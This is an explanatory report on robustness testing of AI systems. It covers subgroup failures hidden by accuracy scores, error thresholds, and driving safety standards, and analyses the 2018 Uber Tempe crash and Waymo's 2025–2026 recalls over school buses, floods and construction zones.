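# Robustness Testing of Deployed AI Systems: Driving, Face Recognition and Content Moderation

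## What robustness testing measures, and why test accuracy is not enough

Robustness testing checks whether an AI system still works when its inputs differ from those its developers built and tested it on. A car that brakes for pedestrians at noon may not brake for them at midnight. A face recognition system that works on passport photographs may do badly on frames from a street camera, and a model that flags hate speech may miss it once a user misspells a slur. These systems take different kinds of input, or modalities (camera images in the car, text on the platform), but most of them are built around a classifier, a model that sorts each input into one of a few categories, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian".

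Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, call a model robust if changes to its input, within a range that the tester specifies, do not push its performance below a tolerance that the tester also specifies. Without the range, "robust" is a claim about nothing in particular. The tolerance depends on the use, and a model that supports a doctor's decisions needs a tighter one than a spam filter. The simplest measure in their primer is a ratio, accuracy on the changed inputs divided by accuracy on the original ones, so a model that falls from 96% to 72% in rain scores 0.75. (A model that was bad to begin with can get an excellent ratio, so the figure means little without the original accuracy beside it.)

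### How a 99% score can hide a failure

Developers normally test a classifier on held-out data. They collect examples, label each with the right answer, randomly set some aside, train the model on the rest, and measure how often it classifies the set-aside examples correctly. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training data. But the method relies on the assumption that inputs in use will come from the same distribution as the collected examples. Ben Braiek and Khomh think this assumption fails in most cases, because a finite dataset can hardly represent every input a system will receive.

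Even where the assumption holds, the score is an average. Suppose a test set has 10,000 street crossings, and in 100 of them the pedestrian wears reflective clothing at night. If a system gets 9,895 of the other 9,900 crossings right but misses the pedestrian in 95 of these 100, its accuracy is still 99%. Overall accuracy weights each condition by its share of the test set, so failures in a condition with a 1% share can lower the score by at most one percentage point.

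According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation that tests and rates cars, automatic emergency braking for pedestrians cuts pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads, where most of the fatal ones happen. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports both findings, along with a new experiment in which researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards a crossing dummy in various outfits. The Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, whatever the street lighting. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. IIHS had earlier rated the CR-V "advanced" for night-time braking, in a test whose dummies wore black shirts and blue trousers.

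The American Automobile Association (AAA) ran a similar trial on four more cars in its *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025). Night-time avoidance had risen to 60%, from 0% in the association's 2019 test. But the effect of high-visibility clothing at night ranged from better avoidance to complete loss of detection. Seven cars are enough to show that the blind spot exists but too few to show how common it is.

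The best-studied example comes from medicine. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. They measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with a collapsed lung above a random patient without one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on patients who already had a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition, and 0.77 on those who didn't. Because 80% of the pneumothorax cases had drains, the overall score mostly reflected the model's performance on patients who had already received treatment.

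Training can make matters worse, since developers usually train a model to minimise its average error. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) proves this for a constructed family of examples with simple linear models, where rare subclasses make up a share α of the data. Ordinary training reaches an accuracy of only O(α) on the worst subclass, so accuracy there falls to zero as α does. Minimising the error of the worst group instead gives an accuracy of 1 − O(α), which is close to perfect when α is small. Real datasets need not behave this way, but the proof shows that a model can fail on a rare condition because of what its developers chose to optimise, even when the condition is learnable.

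One remedy is to report accuracy separately for each condition, but it is hard to know which conditions to separate. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find them: having experts list and label subgroups in advance, having an expert look for patterns in the model's errors, and having an algorithm group similar cases and compare their error rates. The algorithm did well on the chest X-rays, where 84% of the pneumothorax cases in its low-error group had chest drains, against 17% in its high-error group. It barely separated the subgroups in a set of bone X-rays. Six years later, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) still describes the standard practice as splitting results by recorded attributes such as age and sex. Splitting the chest X-ray results that way would not have revealed that the model did worse on patients without drains.

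### Where the failures come from

Natural variation is the variation that occurs in ordinary use, such as blur, sensor noise, an unusual jacket or a typo. It existed when the developers collected their data, though they may have collected too little of it. The reflective strips count as natural variation because nobody wore them to cause an error.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it processes in use. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) gives a standard example, a network that learned from clean, sunny images and then has to work in rain. The shift can also arise after deployment, as when slang changes or an election creates new targets of abuse after a platform's moderation model was trained. Researchers measure the effect by comparing performance on data like the training data with performance on the shifted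 data. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, uses this comparison and shows that large drops occur. It cannot show how often they occur, because it includes only datasets with large drops and leaves out others whose shifts did little harm.

Deliberate manipulation is a different kind of problem, because an attacker chooses inputs on which the system fails. A fault that occurs once in a million random inputs may be tolerable, but an attacker who finds that input can send it repeatedly. Accuracy on held-out data does not measure this risk because, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) explains, the defender faces inputs from a distribution that only the attacker knows. A random test set is also unlikely to contain such cases, and *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning* (2019) notes that overall accuracy on random samples was never a tool for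 finding rare errors.

Natural variation, distribution shift and manipulation overlap slightly. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) notes that an attacker can also cause a distribution shift. But testing for natural variation requires more varied samples, testing for shift requires fresh data, and testing for manipulation requires a tester who is actively trying to break the system.

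### Two kinds of error, and the threshold between them

Many classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the system reports a match or a violation. A false positive is a false alarm, such as flagging a harmless post. A false negative is a match or violation that the system misses. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but adds false negatives.

Take 100,000 posts of which 700 are hateful. That share, 0.7%, is the average that Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, found when annotators labelled 240,000 randomly sampled tweets from a single day in 2022. The rest of the example is invented:

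| Setting | Hateful posts caught | False negatives | False positives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 | 560 | 140 | 4,965 | 94.9% |
| Threshold 0.9 | 210 | 490 | 200 | 99.3% |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 700 | 0 | 99.3% |

By accuracy, the strict setting is no better than having no classifier, and the setting that catches most of the hate looks worst. At the lower threshold, only about one flag in ten is correct. That may be fine if a person reviews each flag, but it is hard to defend if the platform deletes posts automatically. Testing cannot settle which setting to use, because that depends on how much harm each kind of error does and who bears it.

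The trade-off in practice is at least as severe. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that, with the best public models, human moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. For English, 10% is 5.1 million tweets a day. If moderators reviewed 1%, they would catch only 20–40% of hateful tweets in most of the languages and countries studied. Platforms may do better with their private models and data.

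A threshold set on one kind of data may also not give the same error rate on another. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill, 2026) studied nine detectors that try to tell AI-written text from human writing. It set each detector's threshold so that only 1% of unaltered human documents were falsely flagged as AI-written, then altered the human documents in ways that happen routinely, such as grammar correction or stray invisible characters. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 100%. Earlier evaluations had mostly altered only the machine-written texts, so they could not have detected this problem.

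### Testing, proof, approval and monitoring

Testing, certification, approval and monitoring are different activities, and an AI system can undergo any one of them without the others. People often use the terms almost interchangeably when they describe AI products.

Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and counting errors. The result applies to those inputs and may also hold for similar ones. Testers need to know the right output for each input, which takes more work when the inputs are new. Software engineers call this the oracle problem.

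A robustness guarantee is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit alters the model's output on a given input. Papers often call it a certificate, though it involves no official approval. One common way to get a guarantee, randomised smoothing, takes a vote over the model's outputs on many noisy copies of the input. The proof covers every change within the limit, including those nobody thought to test, but none beyond it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that, for a distortion that slants the image, a verification program proved a classifier robust on 76 of 100 images at a limit of 0.1, but on only 4 at a limit of 0.2. The other 96 include images that the program gave up on after 20 minutes, so not all of them were shown to be vulnerable. A proof that the output stays the same also doesn't show that the output is correct, though this test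 used only images that the classifier already got right.

Approval is a decision by an official or accredited body that people may use a product. It can be no more reliable than the evidence behind it, which may include tests and guarantees. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues worried that a regulator could approve a model like their pneumothorax detector on its overall score, and that patients without a chest drain would be harmed as a result.

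Monitoring begins after the other activities end, once the system is in use. NIST, the US standards institute, includes everything from incident tracking to field studies under this heading and considers it crucial because AI systems behave in variable and unpredictable ways. Evaluation before release often fails to anticipate real-world performance, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* cites in calling for better tests. But monitoring is still immature. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on three practitioner workshops and a literature review, mostly lists gaps, barriers and open questions. The table above shows one difficulty. A user whose harmless post is removed may complain, but a hateful post that the classifier misses may leave no trace in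 the operator's records.

### What it means for a method to transfer

Much of this toolkit was developed for images. A claim that a method "transfers" to another modality, such as text, may mean that the tool runs there, that it finds real faults there, or that its pass mark is still meaningful there. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Running the attack tool is the easy part of robustness testing. An image attack adjusts pixels, and a text attack swaps words, until the classifier makes a mistake.

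The mistake is a real fault only if the right answer stayed the same. With images it nearly always does, because the change is too small to see. With text, one changed word can alter the meaning, as *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) points out, and the classifier may then be correct to change its answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) checked two well-known word-swapping attacks by asking people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the altered text kept its meaning. The attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below the 4 that the researchers required to count the meaning as kept. When they tightened the rules on meaning and grammar for one of the attacks, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

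Some of the faults were real. For example, changing "film" to "films" in a sentence that told readers to skip the film flipped a review classifier's output from negative to positive. But more recent attacks can still change a text's meaning. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), human judges found that only 7% of the altered texts they checked had kept their meaning, while 63% had changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of those texts came from attacks on one specially hardened model, so the method as a whole probably preserves meaning more often than this.

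The pass mark is the hardest part of image robustness testing to apply to other systems. A standard image test allowed each pixel to change by at most 8/255 of its range. Failing proved that a model was fragile, although passing did not prove it safe, and everyone could compare results. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that work on large language models no longer has an agreed limit on the change or a clear measure of success. Moderation classifiers fall between these two cases. They output a label, so testers can count errors, but there is no agreed limit on how far a text may change.

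A high test score may also predict little about how a model performs in use. Tonneau and colleagues scored hate speech models by average precision, which is higher when a model ranks hateful posts above the rest. The models averaged 87.2% on functional tests (short cases that each probe a known difficulty) and 9.4% on the representative day of tweets. Part of that gap arises because average precision falls when hateful posts are rare, even if the model is just as good at distinguishing them from other posts. Even so, scoring 87.2% on functional tests is far from showing that a platform could rely on a model. A passing score can also stop being meaningful when the type of input stays the same, as the CR-V's night-time rating did when the test dummy's clothing was changed.

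This report uses automated driving and face recognition to evaluate the methods. Both have failed publicly, with results that include a death, recalls and wrongful arrests, and both have since prompted tests, proofs or official rules. The report uses content moderation to examine whether the methods transfer to systems that classify text, that people deliberately evade, and whose correct answers are often disputed. Researchers have already tried the older methods on content moderation, so there are results to examine.

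## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and the driving safety standards

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but almost everything after detection failed, which makes the crash a good case for judging test methods.

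The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents without assigning blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's records, mostly to a tenth of a second.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), eight radars and eleven cameras. Uber's software combined their data to detect objects, labelled each one as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and predicted where it would go. The prediction depended partly on the label. For example, the software predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, but treated anything labelled "other" as standing still. The software also used the object's tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already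 located it), but ignored that history whenever the label changed.

In Herzberg's case the label kept changing:

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane |
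| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The victim was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never predicted that she would cross it. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it predicted that she would stay out of the car's path. It never labelled her a pedestrian, though the right label might not have been enough, because Uber had not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's measured movement, and only if it kept labelling that person a pedestrian.

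At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency but did not brake for another second. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, and had also capped how quickly braking could increase. If avoiding a collision required harder or faster braking than these limits allowed, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real, or until the human operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began, and the car travelled about 60 feet before it ended.

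When the second was over, the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make an impact less severe, so it sounded an alert and started to slow the car gently. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber added the delay to reduce false alarms, because braking violently for hazards that do not exist is also dangerous. It accepted more false negatives in exchange for fewer false positives, and relied on the operator to respond to hazards the system missed. That can be a reasonable tradeoff if the operator is watching the road, but this operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

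The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It recorded its operators on video but rarely checked the footage. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere and there was no rule for which command the brakes should follow if the systems conflicted. Each decision had a practical reason, but together they left one distracted operator as the only backup.

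### What a test of detection accuracy would have missed

A detection test runs the software on recorded scenes and counts how many objects it finds. Such a test would have counted the detection of Herzberg as a success, since the system detected her at about 350 feet and tracked her until impact.

A stricter test that also scored the labels would have recorded errors if its test set included people pushing bicycles. But a test that scores each moment separately can't distinguish a constant wrong label from a changing one. For a pedestrian, "vehicle, vehicle, vehicle" and "vehicle, other, vehicle" both count as three errors, though only the second sequence makes the software drop the tracking history.

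The remaining faults were outside perception, so no detection score could have revealed them. The loss of tracking history and the failure to account for jaywalkers were faults in path prediction, the one-second delay was a braking rule, and the distracted operator was a failure of supervision. Uber's fixes mostly addressed these same areas, and none of them would raise a detection score. Its later software kept the tracking history when a label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing mid-block, and braked in an emergency without the delay, even when braking could only reduce the impact. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second person back in the car.

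The car was within its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to work. Uber allowed testing on mapped routes at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in any weather except heavy rain and snow. The road in Tempe was dry, mapped and lit by street lamps. But the domain left out how people behave on such roads. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Its operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers, and its training course prepared them for this, but its software was not designed to account for jaywalkers.

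### Standards before and after the crash

The established standard at the time of the crash was ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* dates from 2011. The standard covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, such as a radar that stops sending data. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* excludes "nominal performance", which is how well a system does its job when nothing is broken, from its scope. ISO issued the current edition in December 2018. A 12-week ballot on a draft of the next version of Part 8 is due to start on 14 October 2026.

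Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Its software discarded the tracking history and delayed braking, as Uber had designed it to. A developer could therefore have followed ISO 26262 carefully and still built a car with these flaws.

ISO 21448, which addresses this gap, came after the crash. ISO published a forerunner in January 2019 and the full standard in June 2022. The 2022 edition is still current, although a revision was at the working-draft stage in July 2026. The standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers risk from "functional insufficiencies", which are omissions in the specification or inadequate performance by the system. As *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains, an insufficiency may lead to dangerous behaviour only in specific circumstances, called a triggering condition. In Tempe, the specification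 left out jaywalkers, the software performed badly at recognising a person with a bicycle, and Herzberg's mid-block crossing was the triggering condition.

It is less clear whether the standard would cover the operator's phone use. The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. Uber banned phone use, which suggests that the exclusion applies. But Uber had caught 18 operators breaking the ban between April 2017 and February 2018, which makes it hard to argue that another case was unforeseeable.

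ISO 21448 divides scenarios according to whether the developer knows about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. This gives four classes:

- Known and not hazardous: the car already handles the situation, as with a pedestrian on a marked crosswalk that the software reliably predicts.
- Known and hazardous: the developer has identified a situation that the car handles badly, and has to change the system or restrict where it drives.
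- Unknown and hazardous: the car would behave dangerously, but nobody has found out yet.
- Unknown and not hazardous: the car would cope, but nobody has checked.

The aim is to make the unknown hazardous class as small as possible, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of methods for generating such scenarios. (SOTIF is the usual abbreviation of the standard's title.) *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that risk depends on how often a scenario occurs and how much harm it does, not just on how many scenarios there are. A thousand scenarios that almost never happen may matter less than one common type of crossing.

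The Tempe crash does not fit neatly into one class. Uber knew that people jaywalked, and knew or could have known that its software did not expect them to. It may not have known that a person pushing a bicycle would make the label keep changing, or how dangerous this would be in combination with the rule on tracking history. Anyone who compared the operators' training with the software's design could therefore have seen much of the hazard in advance.

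### A safety case, with one claim worked out

UL 4600 instead requires the developer to make a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that its vehicle is safe. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) adds that the safety claim must be for a particular use in a specified environment, so a safety case for Tempe in dry weather would not cover Pittsburgh in snow.

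Underwriters Laboratories (2020) published the first edition of this standard on 1 April 2020, also after the crash. The latest is the third edition, from March 2023. The scope of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) assumes that nobody supervises the driving, so it fits the driverless taxis now in service, some of which Waymo has had to recall, better than a test car with an operator. While the standard was still a draft, the NTSB did not expect it to give comprehensive guidance on testing cars like Uber's.

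*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) gives an example from that draft, the claim that the car's perception performs acceptably. A developer had to support this claim with at least the rates of false negatives (objects the system misses) and false positives (objects that are not there). Herzberg would have counted as neither, because she was there and the system detected her. The draft also allowed "other relevant metrics" but left the developer to identify them.

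A claim closer to the Tempe crash would be that the car, on roads where it is permitted to drive, stops for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk whenever it physically can. The argument is that the car will stop if it detects the person early, predicts the crossing and brakes in time. The table below sketches the evidence a developer might offer for each step and compares it with Uber's software in March 2018.

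| Step in the argument | Possible evidence | Uber's software in March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the person early enough to stop | Detection distances by day and night, for people with bicycles, prams and luggage | Detected Herzberg at about 350 feet |
| The car predicts the crossing even if the label changes | Runs in which testers force the label to change and check the predicted path | Dropped the tracking history at every change |
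| The car brakes as soon as it predicts a collision | Braking times and stopping distances on a test track | Waited one second, then slowed gently |

Writing the claim this way makes it harder to rely on a good detection rate alone, because the detection rate supports only one of the three steps. A reviewer could also see which step has no evidence. But someone still has to pick the right claim, and a developer that forgot jaywalkers when it designed the software could forget them again when it wrote the safety case.

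### How scenario-based testing works

Much of the evidence for such a claim comes from scenario-based testing, in which testers create the situations they want to examine instead of driving many miles and recording whatever happens. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) traces this method to PEGASUS, a research project on testing automated vehicles, and calls exhaustive testing on real roads costly, impractical and dangerous.

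Testers start with a functional scenario, which describes a situation that can occur in the operational design domain, such as "a pedestrian crosses mid-block at night in front of the car". They then choose the variables that matter and give each a range, which produces a logical scenario. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) writes this as a set of pairs (ψᵢ, [aᵢ, bᵢ]), where ψᵢ is a variable and aᵢ and bᵢ are its lowest and highest values. Choosing one value xᵢ from each range gives a concrete scenario, which testers can run.

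For a crossing like Herzberg's, the variables might include the car's speed (25 to 45 mph), the pedestrian's walking speed (0.8 to 2 metres per second), the crossing angle, the street lighting, and how far ahead of the car she steps into the road. Ten values for each of these five variables produce 100,000 concrete scenarios. A sixth variable with ten values, such as the size of the object she is pushing, raises the total to a million. Testers therefore sample from the ranges or search for the combinations most likely to cause a failure.

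They also need to know what counts as failing. This is the oracle problem again, but it is fairly easy in driving because a tester can usually check whether the car hit the dummy or how close it came. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a procedure based on ISO 21448 in which developers start from a suspected weakness, build scenarios that might expose it, and set pass and fail criteria for the car's behaviour.

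Testers do most of these runs in simulation, because a simulated crash hurts nobody. They can then repeat a smaller number on a closed track with a real car and a dummy, and finally drive on public roads.

The Tempe investigation includes small examples of simulated and track testing. Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, would have responded to 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars, then repeated the situation on a track with the same model of Volvo and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. The results agree, which makes each more credible.

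Scenario tests do not measure how often a situation occurs. If a car fails in 2% of mid-block crossings, it fails once every 50,000 miles if such a crossing happens every 1,000 miles, and once every 5,000 miles if it happens every 100. Driving many miles does measure these frequencies. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) describes those miles as a random sequence of concrete scenarios, drawn as they naturally occur. The two methods therefore work best together, with road data supplying the frequencies and scenario tests the failure rates.

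Scenario counts are also hard to compare between companies. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026) notes that researchers disagree on whether a logical scenario, which gives parameters as ranges instead of fixed values, is one scenario or a class of them. A company that reports testing 10,000 scenarios could have tested 10,000 different situations, or one situation at 10,000 different pedestrian walking speeds.

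### Objections to these methods

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* explains that ISO 21448 requires developers to assess known scenarios one by one and to use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough. The standard does not require developers to list the unknown scenarios, which would be impossible.

This reply is sound in principle, but it takes a great many miles to test statistically. Uber's 50,000 trips come to about 560,000 miles if each was a full 11.2-mile loop. If a fleet drove that far without hitting a pedestrian, a common rule for zero events, which divides three by the number of miles, would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one pedestrian per 187,000 miles. Even this assumes that the software and the traffic stay the same, and developers keep changing their software. Uber's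 incident records would not have given much warning either, because none of the 37 crashes and incidents they list between September 2016 and March 2018 involved a test car hitting a pedestrian.

Simulation has a different weakness, because a simulator contains only what its builders put in. In its simulation, Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at constant speed. Those assumptions were acceptable for roughly estimating what emergency braking could do, but simulating Uber's software with perfect labels would have removed the fault that the testers needed to find.

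Testers usually check simulated results on a track, as Thatcham did. Track tests also simplify real conditions, as IIHS found when reflective strips on a dummy's clothing stopped two cars from braking for it. Developers can also run the software on a reconstruction of a real event. Uber did this with its September 2018 version and reported that the car would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Uber already knew about the crash when it changed the software. A better test would use crossings that the engineers had not seen.

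The most serious objection to safety cases is that a company can decide to launch first and write the argument afterwards. The company chooses the claims, and the draft of UL 4600 also left it some freedom over the evidence. A published safety case may not help outsiders much. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, has released the structure of its safety argument, but *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) notes that it provides no evidence for the claims.

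One answer is to keep checking the argument after launch. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that UL 4600 requires developers to monitor safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show when a safety case no longer holds. For the claim in the table, a developer might count how often the predicted path of a pedestrian jumps when the label changes. If the count exceeds a preset limit, the developer has to act. The paper also points out that the standard and the literature around it give many examples of indicators but often don't explain how these make the car safer. It proposes a second set of indicators to check whether the first set works.

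California requires companies to report how often their automated systems disengage and hand control back to a person. The NTSB relays the criticism that a company could improve its figures by making the system disengage less readily, which might make the car more dangerous. An outside reviewer would make such manipulation harder. In 2019, the NTSB recommended that the federal road safety regulator require safety self-assessments from companies testing on public roads and evaluate them. Filing was voluntary at the time, and only 16 companies had filed an assessment, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

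## Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Uber's test car in Tempe had an operator who was supposed to step in, but a Waymo taxi can at most request advice from a remote employee when its software is uncertain. In autumn 2025, these taxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, and they kept doing so after Waymo had updated every car. Over the same period, Waymo published figures that put its cars' rate of injury crashes far below that of human drivers. Those figures can be accurate despite the school bus violations, because a crash rate doesn't measure how often cars break traffic rules.

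### Passing stopped school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front and down the left side of the bus while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, learned of this from the news. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened its investigation on 17 October, lists one incident and no crashes. But Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had occurred.

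Atlanta's public schools reported six cases of Waymo taxis driving past stopped school buses between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Austin's school district counted 19 in the first months of the school year. The district said that in one case the taxi drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

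Waymo explained the cause in its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software has features that keep a taxi from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. These features had not caused the problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a taxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the taxi on to clear the path.

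The software had therefore recognised the bus and begun to yield. It would have passed a detection test, as would the software in the car that killed Herzberg in Tempe. Even a scenario-based test with a stopped bus could have missed the fault if the testers ended each run once the car had stopped. Waymo's explanation also may not account for every incident. If the first one in Atlanta happened in May, a release from August can't have caused it.

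Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It said the update made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district told NHTSA of five incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district wanted Waymo to stop driving during school drop-off and pick-up hours. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo filed one on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

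By late January 2026 Austin had documented 23 incidents, and a district spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that the violations had continued after the recall. At least one had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of that incident, which happened on the morning of 12 January. A Waymo taxi coming from the opposite direction stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers passed the same bus, so driving better than humans may be a low standard here.

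On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles, according to *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026) in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents. A recall query examines whether a manufacturer's remedy worked. NHTSA said it opened this one because "a majority of incidents occurred after" Waymo completed the fix, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

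That majority does not prove that the fix had no effect. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months when Waymo finished replacing it, and almost a year passed between the replacement and the query. Even if incidents had become several times rarer, the longer period could contain more of them. To measure the change, NHTSA would need the number of stopped buses that the taxis met in each period. Waymo's eight months without a citation are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a violation leads to a citation only if someone catches it, and schools close for the summer.

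### Failures to detect and failures to respond

Waymo's four 2026 recalls over flooded roads, construction zones, closed lanes and police hand signals involve different mixtures of these two kinds of failure.

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that the taxi detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and carried on. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the taxi away. The software had detected the hazard but responded wrongly. The right response is hard to program because a car that stops on a fast road for every large puddle may get hit from behind. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from fast roads at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding.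 This narrowed the cars' operational design domain but did not change how they respond to deep water.

Waymo's taxis entered freeway construction zones at least partly because they failed to recognise them. In April, taxis in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones six times because they did not recognise the closures. In May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a passenger said that his taxi sped up near the construction signs and that police chased it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the May events happened because the taxis prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, which leaves unclear whether the software recognised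 the closures. Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software in June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

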